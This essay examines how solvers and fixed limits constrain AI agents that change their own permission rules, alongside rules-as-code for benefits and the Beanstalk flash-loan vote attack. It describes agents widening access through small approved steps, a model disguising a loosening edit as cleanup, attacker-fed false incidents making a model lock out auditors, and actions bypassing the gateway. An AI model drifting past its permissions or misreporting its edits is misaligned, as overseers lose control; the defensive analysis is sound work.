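Governments already use software to calculate taxes and many benefits, so the practical question is often whether outsiders can check the code. According to the Beeck Center, no US government agency makes its eligibility code open source. Merigoux and colleagues describe errors in a French military payroll system that handled 174 kinds of bonus and supplement. Some families received a few cents in pay, and others learned years later that they owed the state large sums. In the United States, a faulty implementation gave nearly a million people the wrong Covid relief payment or none at all. Supporters of rules as code hope shared, public code will make errors easier to find, give applicants the same answer at every office, and let legislators test a reform before passing it.

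The main objection is that code fixes one contestable reading of the law. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examines this through French housing benefit, whose official source code the researchers could not obtain. They rebuilt the calculation and interviewed the ministry officials who write the housing rules. They identified three kinds of choice that developers make unnoticed when translating the law, which the researchers call imprecision, simplification and invisibilisation. They also found that errors in the published legal texts are common, so even a faithful translation may reproduce a mistake.

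The objection applies at least as strongly to closed software, which also has to commit to one reading. Claimants can hardly dispute an interpretation they can't see. But publishing the code could give the programmer's reading more authority. The OECD defines rules as code as "an official version of rules" that machines can use. Officials may come to treat an official version as the law itself, especially if a solver has proved some of its properties. A legislature could limit that risk by specifying that the statute overrides the code and that claimants can challenge the interpretation behind a result as well as the arithmetic.

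## Rules that a model changes during operation

An AI agent can ask for new permissions several times in an afternoon, whereas legislators may amend a benefit rule once a year. Watson argues that permission review stops working at the scale on which agents operate. A solver can do part of this review by comparing the rules before and after a change for every possible request.

Suppose an agent that compiles market reports may contact three websites, and partway through a report it asks for a fourth. The solver searches $S_{\text{new}} \setminus S_{\text{old}}$, the requests that only the new version of the policy would allow. If it finds one, the edit loosens the policy, even if it also removes other permissions. Otherwise the edit tightens the policy or leaves it unchanged.

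### Small steps and a fixed maximum

Any number of tightenings can follow one another without exceeding the starting policy. If each version allows only requests that the version before it allowed, then

$$S_n \subseteq S_{n-1} \subseteq \dots \subseteq S_1 \subseteq S_0,$$

so the thousandth version allows nothing that the original refused. Nobody has to compare those two versions directly, and it makes no difference whether the model that proposed the edits was careful, careless or under an attacker's control.

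The agent that needs a fourth website can't get it this way, so its operator might allow loosening in small steps, with at most two new destinations per change. But if the software compares each change only with the previous version, the limit resets every time, which allows cumulative drift. After $n$ changes the agent may have gained up to $2n$ destinations, so 50 changes can add 100 destinations that the original policy refused, even though each change passed its check.

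Capping the total number of destinations helps only partly. With a cap of ten, the agent could still replace every original destination over time, and one of the new ones could belong to an attacker.

A fixed maximum $M$, the set of rights the agent may ever have, prevents both problems. The software accepts a version only if $S_k \subseteq M$, which takes one query per change, however many changes came before. Because the software checks each version before it takes effect, it doesn't have to decide whether some series of changes could leak a right, which is undecidable. The guarantee depends on the model being unable to change $M$. It also weakens if the operator expands $M$ every time the agent exceeds it, since the drift then continues in $M$.

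### What an edit does to the permit set

The type of edit, such as adding or deleting a rule, does not reliably show whether the policy becomes stricter or looser. For example, deleting a rule that refuses requests loosens the policy. The table assumes that rules combine as they do in Cedar and that no other rule makes the edit irrelevant.

| Edit | Direction |
|---|---|
| Delete a permit rule | Tightening |
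| Delete a forbid rule | Loosening |
| Add a condition to a permit rule | Tightening |
| Add a condition to a forbid rule | Loosening |
| Lower the largest permitted refund from $500 to $200 | Tightening |
| Lower the approvals needed for a refund from two to one | Loosening |

A model might delete the rule that forbids refunds to new accounts and describe the edit as removing clutter. Comparing the permit sets of the old and new versions would still turn up a refund to a new account that only the new version allows.

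*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, a system that runs agents and lets a component propose changes to its own policy. The component can change only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category. It can't propose changes to the tests and programs that judge its edits, because the edit format has no terms for them. Software calculates the direction of each edit and ignores what the component claims about it.

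Each edit to a rule goes through a fixed series of checks, some of which come from the system's release gates. A release gate is a set of automated tests, written in advance, that a new capability must pass before it ships. One of the reused tests replays a collection of attacks that hide instructions in the agent's input. Each proposed edit must also include a prediction of its effect on recorded cases, and the system closes the proposal if the prediction is wrong. The system can apply an edit that passes without asking anyone if the edit tightens the rules, but an edit that loosens them always needs a person's approval.

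In Soni's demonstration, the system gave every action a risk score and notified someone if the score passed a threshold of 0.80. After some near misses, it proposed lowering the threshold to 0.59. This was a tightening, since more actions would trigger a notice, and the system adopted it automatically. In a separate test on three sets of recorded cases, adjusting thresholds under the same restriction reduced the share of missed detections from 50–67% to zero, with no false alarms before or after.

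These results come from Soni's own test suite, which Soni acknowledges as a basic limitation. Soni also checked all 291 states of a small model of the system. Soni reports that in those states no action happens without a permission token, an agent does nothing after a supervisor halts it, and nobody can use a token twice. These properties don't establish that the software correctly calculates an edit's direction, and the separation between automatic and human decisions depends on that calculation.

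### When tightening does harm

Under this arrangement, Soni writes, "an unattended system can only converge toward caution." But caution can also do damage. Suppose an auditor's account reads thousands of payment records in one night at the end of a quarter, and a model mistakes this for data theft and adds a rule that blocks the account. Because the rule tightens the policy, it takes effect at once, and nobody is checking the payments any more. An attacker who could feed the model false incidents might use the same route to shut out the people most likely to notice the attack.

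A maximum can't catch this, because the new permit set is still inside it. The operator also needs a floor $L$, so the complete check on each version is $L \subseteq S_k \subseteq M$.

For a system that changes its own rules, a sensible floor of permissions would let auditors read the records, the security team suspend the agent, and an administrator restore an earlier version of the rules. Rule changes must not remove these permissions, and the model must not be able to edit the floor itself. Mistaken restrictions can still accumulate outside the floor, because the system can add them by itself but someone has to notice each one and approve its reversal.

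### Restrictions that an agent adds for itself

Some systems guarantee containment by design, so they need no solver to compare versions. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent write its own restrictions and enforces them in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls access to files, networks and other programs.

A study of the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for AI agents found 1,361 statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action. Software could check 1,127 of these by observing the system, but 73.6% of those depended on details of the project or the current task. For example, nobody can enforce "run the full test suite before committing" without knowing which command runs the tests. An agent that has read the project can usually identify that command, which is a practical reason to involve it.

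ActPlane has two layers of rules. A privileged process loads the inherited rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them. While it works, the agent can add rules of its own, such as one that stops any attempt to commit code until the tests have succeeded. If $S_0$ is what the inherited rules allow and $A$ is what the agent's own rules allow, the resulting permit set is

$$S_0 \cap A \subseteq S_0,$$

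whatever the agent writes. An attacker who takes control of the agent can at worst leave it with no restrictions of its own, and the inherited ones still apply. Zheng and colleagues therefore claim safety guarantees only for the inherited rules. They treat the agent's own rules as an aid to an agent that is cooperative but makes mistakes.

A rule's layer depends on when it was loaded, so a model can write inherited rules too. In a test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, a model wrote safety rules that ActPlane loaded before each task began. They prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. But the agent can't correct an inherited rule that turns out to be too strict. Enforcement added 1.9% to the running time of agent tasks and up to 8.4% when the computer was building an operating-system kernel.

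### Requests from inside a sandbox

An agent under ActPlane can never gain a permission that its inherited rules refuse, but NVIDIA's OpenShell lets an agent ask for one. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes the procedure, which is off by default. When OpenShell blocks a web request, it tells the agent which program, address, method and path it refused, and how to propose a rule. For example, the agent might ask to let GitHub's command-line program write to the documentation folder of one project. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal, and the agent can use the reason for a rejection to draft a narrower proposal. An approved rule takes effect without a restart. According to the documentation, the developer approves the rule itself, and the agent's explanation is only supporting context.

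In that procedure a person decides on every proposal. OpenShell's developers also describe a version in which its policy prover handles some of them. The software runs the prover on the rules with and without the proposal and looks for new findings, which are risks from a fixed list. The list includes access to the internal addresses where cloud platforms often hand out credentials. If it finds none, the software approves the proposal in about a second. Otherwise the proposal waits for a person or a reviewing agent, who receives the prover's evidence.

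Requiring no new findings is much weaker than requiring containment. An agent proposes a rule because OpenShell has just refused something, so an approved proposal normally loosens the policy. If each of 50 proposals avoids the listed risks, all 50 can pass and gradually widen the agent's access.

OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike* describes a prototype that adds a fixed maximum. The solver Z3 searches for an action that the proposed policy allows and the maximum refuses, where an action consists of a program, a host, a port, a type of connection, a method and a path. Suppose the maximum lets GitHub's program read the issues (discussion pages) of one project:

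| Proposed permission | Result |
|---|---|
| Read issue 123 | Within the maximum |
| Read everything under `/repos/NVIDIA/` | Exceeds it |
| Let any program in the same folder read the issues | Exceeds it |
| Open a raw connection to the same host | Exceeds it |

A raw connection exceeds the maximum because OpenShell does not inspect its contents, so it could carry any request to that host.

The prototype can't yet handle policies that contain refusals, and ignoring refusals in the maximum would be unsafe. If the maximum allowed everything except writing to the administration pages, software that ignored the exception would approve a proposal to write to those pages. The prototype instead returns "Unsupported", which other software must treat as a failed check. Ignoring a refusal in the proposed policy would be less dangerous, since it would only make the proposal look broader than it is.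 OpenShell's adoption of Cedar should help, because Cedar's translator already covers forbid rules. Raman lists the prover as future work.

A proposal inside the maximum can still be wider than the agent needs. OpenShell's developers give the example of an agent that is refused one exact request and asks for a whole directory tree. The prototype discourages this with a second check, which compares the proposal with the current policy and gives each new permission a score:

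| Feature of the new permission | Points |
|---|---|
| Any new permission | 1 |
| A wildcard within one level of the path | 2 |
| A wildcard in the host or program name | 3 |
| A wildcard that covers every level below it | 6 |
| A raw connection where OpenShell previously inspected requests | 8 |

The strictest budget allows each proposal one new permission and one point. A proposal to read a second named issue scores 1 and passes, while a proposal to read everything under `/repos/NVIDIA/` scores 7 and fails. Each proposal is scored against the current policy, so 50 one-point proposals in a row would all pass unless the fixed maximum is also applied.

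OpenShell's developers concluded that the prover could support both checks for the kinds of connection they had modelled. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page now describes a prover that either establishes that the modelled permissions stay within the operator's boundary or identifies an action that exceeds it. These permissions include access that comes from service providers and from the sandbox's own rules.

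### Rules learned from feedback

To set a maximum, someone must decide in advance what the agent may ever do. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that starts with no rules and learns them from feedback while the agent works.

VEPA represents each thing an agent does as a typed event, a record with eight parts: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Each part contains fields whose values come from a fixed list. For example, the data's sensitivity might be "public" or "confidential". A language model fills in the fields and can get them wrong. A rule consists of conditions on the fields and a decision, such as "refuse if the data is confidential and the recipient is external". If no rule applies, VEPA makes no decision, and a fallback such as a language model can decide instead.

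The rules decide a batch of new events, and the system then receives the correct decision for some of them. A language model next proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A verifier, an ordinary program, rejects the patched rule set if a rule uses an undeclared field or value, or if two rules give opposite decisions on the same possible event. Such conflicts are easy to find because each rule only limits some fields to certain values. Two rules can apply to the same event when every field has at least one value that both accept.

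Suppose VEPA already has the rule about confidential data and external recipients, and a patch adds "allow if the action is sending an email and a manager has approved it". Both rules apply to an approved email that sends confidential data outside the company. The verifier rejects the patch and returns that event, which goes into the prompt for later attempts.

The model could remove the conflict in several ways. It could limit the new rule to internal recipients, and the system would still refuse the email. It could also limit the old rule to unapproved emails, or delete it, and either change would allow the email. Deleting it would also leave unapproved emails of the same kind without any rule. All three results are conflict-free, but they can't all be what the company wants. A rule set whose only rule allows every event is also conflict-free. The check guarantees that no event is allowed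 by one rule and refused by another, but it doesn't guarantee that the right events are allowed.

To choose between conflict-free candidates, VEPA relies on past events. It tests up to 30 patches per update on two collections, the events that the current rules decide wrongly or not at all and the events they decide correctly. A regression is an event that moves from right to wrong. Each candidate gets a repair score $R$ on the failures and a preservation score $K$ on the correct decisions, both between 0 and 1, and VEPA selects the candidate with the largest value of

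$$\min(R, K).$$

A candidate with $R = 0.8$ and $K = 0.95$ therefore beats one with $R = 0.9$ and $K = 0.7$.

Regressions count against a patch but don't disqualify it. The unchanged rules have $R = 0$ because, by definition, they fail every event in the first collection. A candidate with $R = 0.6$ and $K = 0.7$ would therefore replace them, even though it breaks many decisions that had been right. The measured damage from VEPA's updates was much smaller, with errors in 3.8% of the events that every compared method had originally decided correctly. The other methods' updates caused errors in 6.6% to 12.7% of those events.

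Regression tests also cover only the events in the collection. Google warns that an agent that fits its policy too closely to existing tests "may fail spectacularly in production". If the collection does not yet contain a confidential email to an outsider, deleting the rule against such emails does not lower VEPA's scores. A containment check would detect that the policy no longer refuses these emails, even without an example of one.

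### Evidence before a rule takes effect

A rule that passes the verifier doesn't decide anything until enough past events support it. Among the labelled events that meet the rule's conditions, let $s$ be the number that agree with its decision and $c$ the number that contradict it. VEPA treats the rule's error rate $q$ as unknown and starts from a uniform prior, meaning that every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand. After the evidence, the plausible error rates follow the posterior distribution

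$$q \mid s, c \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(1 + c,\; 1 + s).$$

With no contradictions, the error rate that $q$ stays below with probability $p$ is

$$u = 1 - (1 - p)^{1/(s+1)}.$$

For 20 confirmations and $p = 0.95$, this gives $1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$, so 20 confirmations without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 13%.

VEPA's default setting is less demanding and activates a rule once the median of the distribution ($p = 0.5$) is at most 5%, which takes 13 confirmations without a contradiction. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 confirmations, and two raise it to about 51. VEPA deactivates the rule if later contradictions push the median above 5%.

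| Confirmations, no contradictions | Median error rate | 95% upper bound | Active by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4.8% | 19.3% | Yes |
| 20 | 3.2% | 13.3% | Yes |
| 58 | 1.2% | 5.0% | Yes |

Under this model, a rule with 13 confirmations still has a 49% chance of being wrong more than 5% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that the system could learn from sparse feedback. An operator can set a stricter limit, and can apply it only to allow rules if wrong permissions are the greater danger. A rule would need 58 confirmations for the 95% bound to be at most 5%.

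Even these figures are probably optimistic. VEPA evaluates a new rule on all the evidence so far, including the events that led the model to propose it, so a rule can begin with a good record on cases it was written to fit. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using separate evidence, or only events that arrive after the rule exists, though this would delay activation. The calculation also assumes that future events resemble past ones, but an attacker who finds the 5% of cases that a rule gets wrong can send only those.

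### How well the learned rules performed

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded agent actions from three benchmarks of safe and unsafe behaviour, 3,293 examples in all. In each round, the rules decided new events before the system received the correct answers for half of them. By the last round, active rules decided about 80% of new events on ASSEBench-Safety, 89% on ASSEBench-Security and 88% on ATBench.

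The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1. Here, wrong permissions and wrong refusals both lower the score. On the events its rules decided, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, ahead of the best alternative by 0.02 and 0.09. The next table gives results for all three benchmarks mixed together. LiSA and AGrail store their lessons as text that a language model interprets.

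| Feedback | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of events | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Half of events, one label in ten wrong | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 5% of events | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The comparison somewhat favours VEPA because it covers only events for which VEPA had enough evidence to activate a rule. VEPA also came first when all events were scored, with a language model deciding those that had no active rule. Its lead was smaller when the wrong labels were concentrated on prompt-injection attacks, with scores of 0.83 for VEPA and 0.81 for the best alternative.

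The scores are hard to reconcile with the 5% limit on each rule's estimated error. An F1 of 0.76 means that roughly a quarter of the decisions were wrong, unless one of the two decisions is rare among the covered events. Reusing evidence may explain part of the gap, and the scores also include the early rounds.

Removing the verifier lowered the score by 0.13, the largest drop from removing any single part. Activating rules without waiting for evidence lowered it by 0.03, and using a simpler search for patches lowered it by 0.04. Undecided events counted as errors, so the score reflects both how many events the rules decided and how well they decided them. These results are good evidence that checking a model's patches improves the rules it accumulates, but they don't show that a rule was right because it passed the verifier.

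VEPA's rules can change only within the vocabulary they start with, so a patch can't describe a new kind of attack that depends on something no field records. The rules also can't express requirements about the order of events.

VEPA has no fixed maximum either. It can activate an allow rule based on past feedback without a person's approval, whereas Soni's system would wait for approval. An operator could add a maximum with little extra machinery by writing a few refuse rules that are always active and no patch may change. The existing conflict check would then reject any allow rule that overlapped them, however much evidence supported it.

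## Inputs and enforcement outside the proof

VEPA's rules read fields that a language model fills in, so a sound rule can still decide an event wrongly if one of those fields is wrong. A proof about a rule set also assumes that each request describes the real situation and that the agent waits for the decision before acting.

### One request from event to decision

Suppose a company forbids sending confidential files to outsiders. An employee asks an AI assistant to "send the pricing draft to our adviser". The assistant's model picks a file and an email address and writes a tool call. A gateway, the enforcement point, holds the call while software assembles the request. The software takes the employee's identity from a login token, the file's label from the document store and the recipient's employer from the staff directory. The rule set then allows or refuses the request.

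A solver can prove that these rules never let a file with the label "confidential" go to an outsider. The proof takes the following facts for granted:

| Assumed fact | Where it comes from | A failure that leaves the proof valid |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Login token | Somebody has stolen the employee's session |
| How sensitive the file is | A label that a model assigned at upload | The model labelled a confidential file "public" |
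| Whether the recipient works for the company | Staff directory | The recipient left yesterday, and the directory updates weekly |
| What the employee meant | The model's tool call | Two files fit "the pricing draft", and the model chose the wrong one |
| That the action waits for a decision | The gateway | The assistant can also upload files from a command line |

Let $m(e)$ be the request that the software builds for a real event $e$. For every request $r$ to send a file to an outsider, the solver has proved

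$$\text{allow}(r) \Rightarrow \text{label}(r) \neq \text{confidential}.$$

The company needs two more premises to conclude that no confidential file leaves. The event $e$ must happen only if the rules allow $m(e)$, and $m(e)$ must carry the label "confidential" whenever the file is confidential. Neither premise is about the rules, so the solver can't check either one from them alone.

Security engineers call the first premise complete mediation. It is hard to establish by testing the gateway, because actions may bypass the gateway entirely, such as when a script writes directly to a database. An operator can close many such routes by giving the mail server's password only to the gateway and blocking the assistant's other network connections.

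### A correct rule and a wrong label

The way an author writes a rule affects how much harm a bad label does. Here are two versions of the company's rule:

```
// Version A
permit (principal, action == Action::"sendFile", resource);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendFile", resource)
when { !context.recipientInternal && resource.label == "confidential" };

// Version B
permit (principal, action == Action::"sendFile", resource)
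when { context.recipientInternal || resource.label == "public" };
```

Both pass the ceiling that bars files labelled "confidential" from leaving. But if a confidential file is on its way to an outsider, they respond differently to errors in its label:

| Label on the confidential file | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| "confidential" | Refuse | Refuse |
| "Confidential" | **Send** | Refuse |
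| No label | **Send** | Refuse |
| "public" | **Send** | **Send** |

Cedar compares text exactly, so a difference in capitalization is enough to avoid version A's refusal. A missing label causes an error that makes Cedar ignore the rule, so version A loses its refusal and version B loses its permission. Cedar's validator protects against missing labels only if the application's records match the schema.

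Version B is safer, but it can't help with the last row, because the request describes a public file and the company wants public files to be sent.

### What a small error rate adds up to

If a model gets a fact wrong 3% of the time, about 300 of every 10,000 decisions rest on a wrong fact. The harm depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose all 10,000 requests concern outsiders, 1,000 of the files are confidential, and the model mislabels 3% of both the confidential files and the rest. Version B then sends out 30 confidential files and refuses to send 270 harmless ones.

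Most requests depend on several facts. With five facts, each wrong 3% of the time and independently of the others, the share of requests with at least one error is

$$1 - 0.97^5 \approx 14\%.$$

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each rewording of a document has an independent 3% chance of getting the wrong label, 50 rewordings give the attacker a 78% chance of at least one success.

An error rate of 3% is realistic for current extraction. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) describes a method for training models to meet written requirements, such as citing only the documents provided. A model first turns each output into a structured record of its claims, calculations, citations and tool calls, and fixed rules then check the record. Across 10,000 test outputs, the rules always gave the same verdict on the same record. The records were less reliable, but Ball reports that extraction errors fell from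 11.4% to 3.2% as the extracting models improved. The paper elsewhere gives extraction accuracy as 94% or 96%, so the 3.2% is best treated as approximate.

Ball tried to reduce these errors by having software check each record against the original output and by combining the extractions of several models. The combination lowered the error rate to 1.4% of records. Rerunning a single model would help much less. Five runs of the same extraction agreed 99.6% of the time, so most wrong records were probably wrong in every run. Ball also warns that systematic failures on certain kinds of output could create blind spots.

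The errors also affected what the trained models learned. For each percentage point of extraction error that Ball removed, the rate at which the models broke the requirements fell by about 0.8 points.

### The same rules with better evidence

An experiment by Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, isolates the effect of the inputs. Their system decides whether an organisation should let its agents use a tool from an outside developer. Software converts evidence about the tool into facts, such as "can run commands" or "contacts the network", and fixed logical rules then reject the tool or admit it, sometimes with restrictions. They tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones whose descriptions gave nothing away. They kept the rules the same and added evidence in four stages:

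| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Also system calls during a run | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Also effects in a mock environment | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Also the source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

With only 16 tools, each decision is worth about six percentage points, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The jump from the first row to the second is more convincing. The final row shows that more evidence can also make results worse. The source code revealed that one harmless administration tool could run programs and capture the screen, so the rules rejected it.

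Ravindran and Deochake conclude that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Their rules always give the same answer for the same facts, which makes a mistake easy to reproduce and repair, but the system repeats it every time until somebody notices. They also assume that the enforcement software works and that no tool can tamper with it.

### Actions that nobody listed

An agent may attempt something that the rule writers never considered. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that sends such a request to a person, whereas Cedar refuses it by default. The system refuses an action if any matching rule forbids it. Otherwise, it asks for human review if a rule requires review, if a required document such as a change approval is missing or unreliable, or if no rule matches. It allows the action only if none of these conditions applies.

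In 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave allowed nothing that it should have refused or sent for review. Without the automatic review of unknown actions, it wrongly allowed 12.84% of all cases, and without the checks on documents it wrongly allowed 28.73%. The benchmark's answers follow the same logic as the system, so the perfect score is weak evidence about real organisations, but the comparison shows how much each safeguard reduced wrong approvals in the benchmark.

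A second test used 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people judged the scenarios independently and agreed on every one. VeriWeave again allowed nothing they would have stopped, but it sent for review 30 of the 80 actions they would have allowed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that if too many low-risk cases reach reviewers, the reviewers may start approving them mechanically or teams may bypass the check, which would defeat its purpose.

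The safeguard also works only if unknown actions are labeled as unknown. If a model translates "put the file on a public web page" into the familiar action "share a file", a rule matches and nobody reviews the action. VeriWeave also relies on its sources of identity, documents and policies being trustworthy, and its tests don't cover an attacker who controls one of them.

Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, filter unknown actions out. They had language models propose responses to 200 real security incidents at a financial-sector organisation, using a catalogue of five actions:

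- collecting evidence
- isolating a computer
- resetting administrators' passwords
- blocking a network address
- restoring a computer

Software removes and logs any suggestion that is not in the catalogue, because guessing the nearest match could change its meaning. But if a new kind of attack needs a sixth action, the plan will lack it unless an analyst reads the log. This problem didn't arise in the test, since none of the 800 stored plans contained an unlisted action.

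A fixed verifier removed 466 listed actions that needed an approval the records didn't contain. Of these, 431 were proposals to restore a computer. The verifier was still needed when the rules were in the prompt. Adding them lowered the share of GPT-5.2's plans with a violation from 54% to 47%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 36% to 87%.

The verifier found no violations in the human analysts' own responses, but the evidence that analysts had approval came from the table that translated their recorded tasks into catalogue actions. Barbieri and colleagues had no logs of actual approvals, so the verifier could not have detected an analyst isolating a computer without permission.

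Blocking a bad step doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The analysts had taken none of the 466 removed actions, so the removals couldn't reduce a plan's overlap with what the analysts had done, and Barbieri and colleagues report that they never did. The study measured compliance and did not follow what happened to the computers. Removing an unapproved restoration may save evidence, but someone still has to get the computer working again.

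### AWS Greenlight

In early December 2026, AWS launched a preview of Greenlight, a service that combines many of the methods described so far. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model drafts rules from material the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls the change would block.

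Greenlight enforces the approved rules at the AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Both are outside the agent's software, so the agent can't edit the rules. By default, the agent can't reach any tool or network destination that the customer hasn't allowed. The service can later propose new rules based on the agent's activity, and the customer decides whether to adopt them.

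Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, reports AWS chief executive Matt Garman's case for the service. Garman said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. (The exact figure is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$.) He claimed that Greenlight's logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule.

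The claim about breaking rules is reasonable for calls that pass through the gateway with accurate data. The claim about misinterpretation is too strong, because a language model interprets the customer's documents when it drafts the rules. Garman's arithmetic also applies to the data. If 0.1% of file labels are wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 decisions uses a wrong label, however good the rules are.

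Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's Chinese trade report *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says AWS's documentation is more careful. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". Greenlight can't identify managers unless a rule or a tool call supplies that information. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so version A doesn't catch "Confidential". Some checks are inconclusive. The permissions analysis covers only the gateway that the customer names and doesn't rule out the agent reaching another.

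Customers also have to decide what the rules should be. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst in the CBINEWS report, points out that security, legal and finance teams must first agree on them, and that a person still has to interpret some instructions, such as using good judgement with upset customers. Garman seems to expect customers to find this difficult. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, quotes him telling AWS's partner companies that customers "need your help" to put such tools into practice.

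Bellamkonda also wants AWS to explain what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. By default, Greenlight refuses tools and destinations that nobody has approved. It is less clear what happens when an agent uses an approved tool, such as email, in an unforeseen way.

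## Abnormal behaviour that breaks no rule

Even if every call passes through the gateway with accurate data, a harmful series of actions can still be allowed, because most rules apply to each request separately. Suppose a shop's refund agent needs a manager's approval only for refunds of $100 or more, and a solver proves that the agent can't issue one of these without approval. If the agent issues 1,000 refunds of $99 in one night, the shop loses $99,000, but the proof is still correct because every refund was below the limit.

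### The limit of a proof about single requests

Let $S$ be the permit set and $\varphi$ the property that the solver checks. Most of the proofs described so far establish that

$$\varphi(r) \text{ holds for every } r \in S.$$

A behavioural anomaly is often a property of a whole history of requests $h = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$. If the rules decide each request independently, the system allows every history whose requests all lie in $S$. To stop the spree, the shop would have to refuse at least one of the refunds in it. But the shop wants an unhappy customer to get $99 back without waiting for a manager, so each of those refunds belongs to the floor $L$, the requests that the rules must allow. Any rule set with $L \subseteq S$ therefore allows all 1,000 refunds, and a better solver or a better target for single requests can't change this.

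Rules that keep running totals can do more, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six such ceilings for AI agents, including one on irreversible effects. Someone still has to decide in advance what to count. Other guarantees for agents cover only one action at a time. For example, the main theorem of *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) is that every protected effect lies within some ceiling that the user issued, a condition that a thousand $99 refunds satisfy.

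The number of refunds makes this night abnormal, but in other cases the order of events does. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, though the rules forbid neither action by itself. They rated ten families of security mechanism against seven requirements, one of which is to limit what an agent can learn by combining information from separate permitted calls. Eight families did nothing to meet this requirement and two partly met it. Every other requirement had at least one family rated better than partial.

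Agents can also divide the work. If ten of them issue 100 refunds each, each agent's total stands out less than if one agent had issued all 1,000. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes a subtler combination, in which an agent cannot access sensitive data but has the authority to approve someone else's access.

The purpose of an action is the hardest thing to recover from a log. A thousand refunds of $99 would be correct if the shop had recalled a $99 kettle that morning. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of software that finds unauthorised AI agents on company computers, describes "behavioural twins", an agent and an ordinary program that run the same script with the same pattern of connections. They differ only in the remote service they contact, so a detector that ignores the service must flag both or neither.

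### A vote with borrowed tokens

In April 2022 an attacker took all the funds held by Beanstalk, a project on the Ethereum blockchain, by winning a vote. Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay at one US dollar. People who deposited tokens in Beanstalk could vote on proposals, and a program carried out the ones that passed. An emergency procedure let a proposal take effect early if it was at least 24 hours old and had the support of two-thirds of the voting power.

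Stephens reconstructs the attack in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. On 16 April the attacker deposited enough tokens to submit two proposals. One was a $250,000 donation to a Ukrainian relief address. The other pointed to an address that contained no code yet, so voters could not read what it would do. A day later the attacker took out a flash loan of more than $1 billion. A flash loan needs no security because the borrower takes it out and repays it within one blockchain transaction, which is cancelled entirely if the repayment fails. The attacker exchanged the money for tokens that carried about 79% of the vote, triggered the emergency procedure, collected Beanstalk's assets and repaid the loan.

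Published figures for the loss differ. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million in *SoK*, a study of attacks on organisations that vote in this way. Morris (2022) also used the larger figure in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*. Beanstalk Farms, the development team, reported a theft of about $77 million in "non-Beanstalk user assets" in its statement *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), which suggests that the larger figure includes Beanstalk's own tokens. Stephens instead attributes the difference to loan repayments, fees and trading losses.

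Every condition of the emergency procedure held, so a proof that no proposal takes effect early without two-thirds of the vote would have been correct. Let $w_v(t)$ be the voting power of voter $v$ at time $t$, $W(t)$ the total, and $Y$ the proposal's supporters. The procedure checked

$$\frac{\sum_{v \in Y} w_v(t)}{W(t)} \ge \frac{2}{3}$$

at the moment of execution. The same check with $t$ fixed before voting opened would have stopped the attack, because tokens acquired later would have carried no vote. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) identifies the same gap, that new tokens gave immediate voting power without any holding period.

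Someone could have written this property beforehand. In February 2020, Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues showed in *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* how an attacker could use a flash loan to take control of Maker, then the largest project in decentralised finance, for about $15 in fees if the lending pools held enough money. They warned Maker, which two weeks later introduced a 24-hour delay between winning a vote and taking control. Beanstalk also had a 24-hour delay, but it came before the decisive votes rather than after them, so the attacker needed the borrowed tokens only for a moment.

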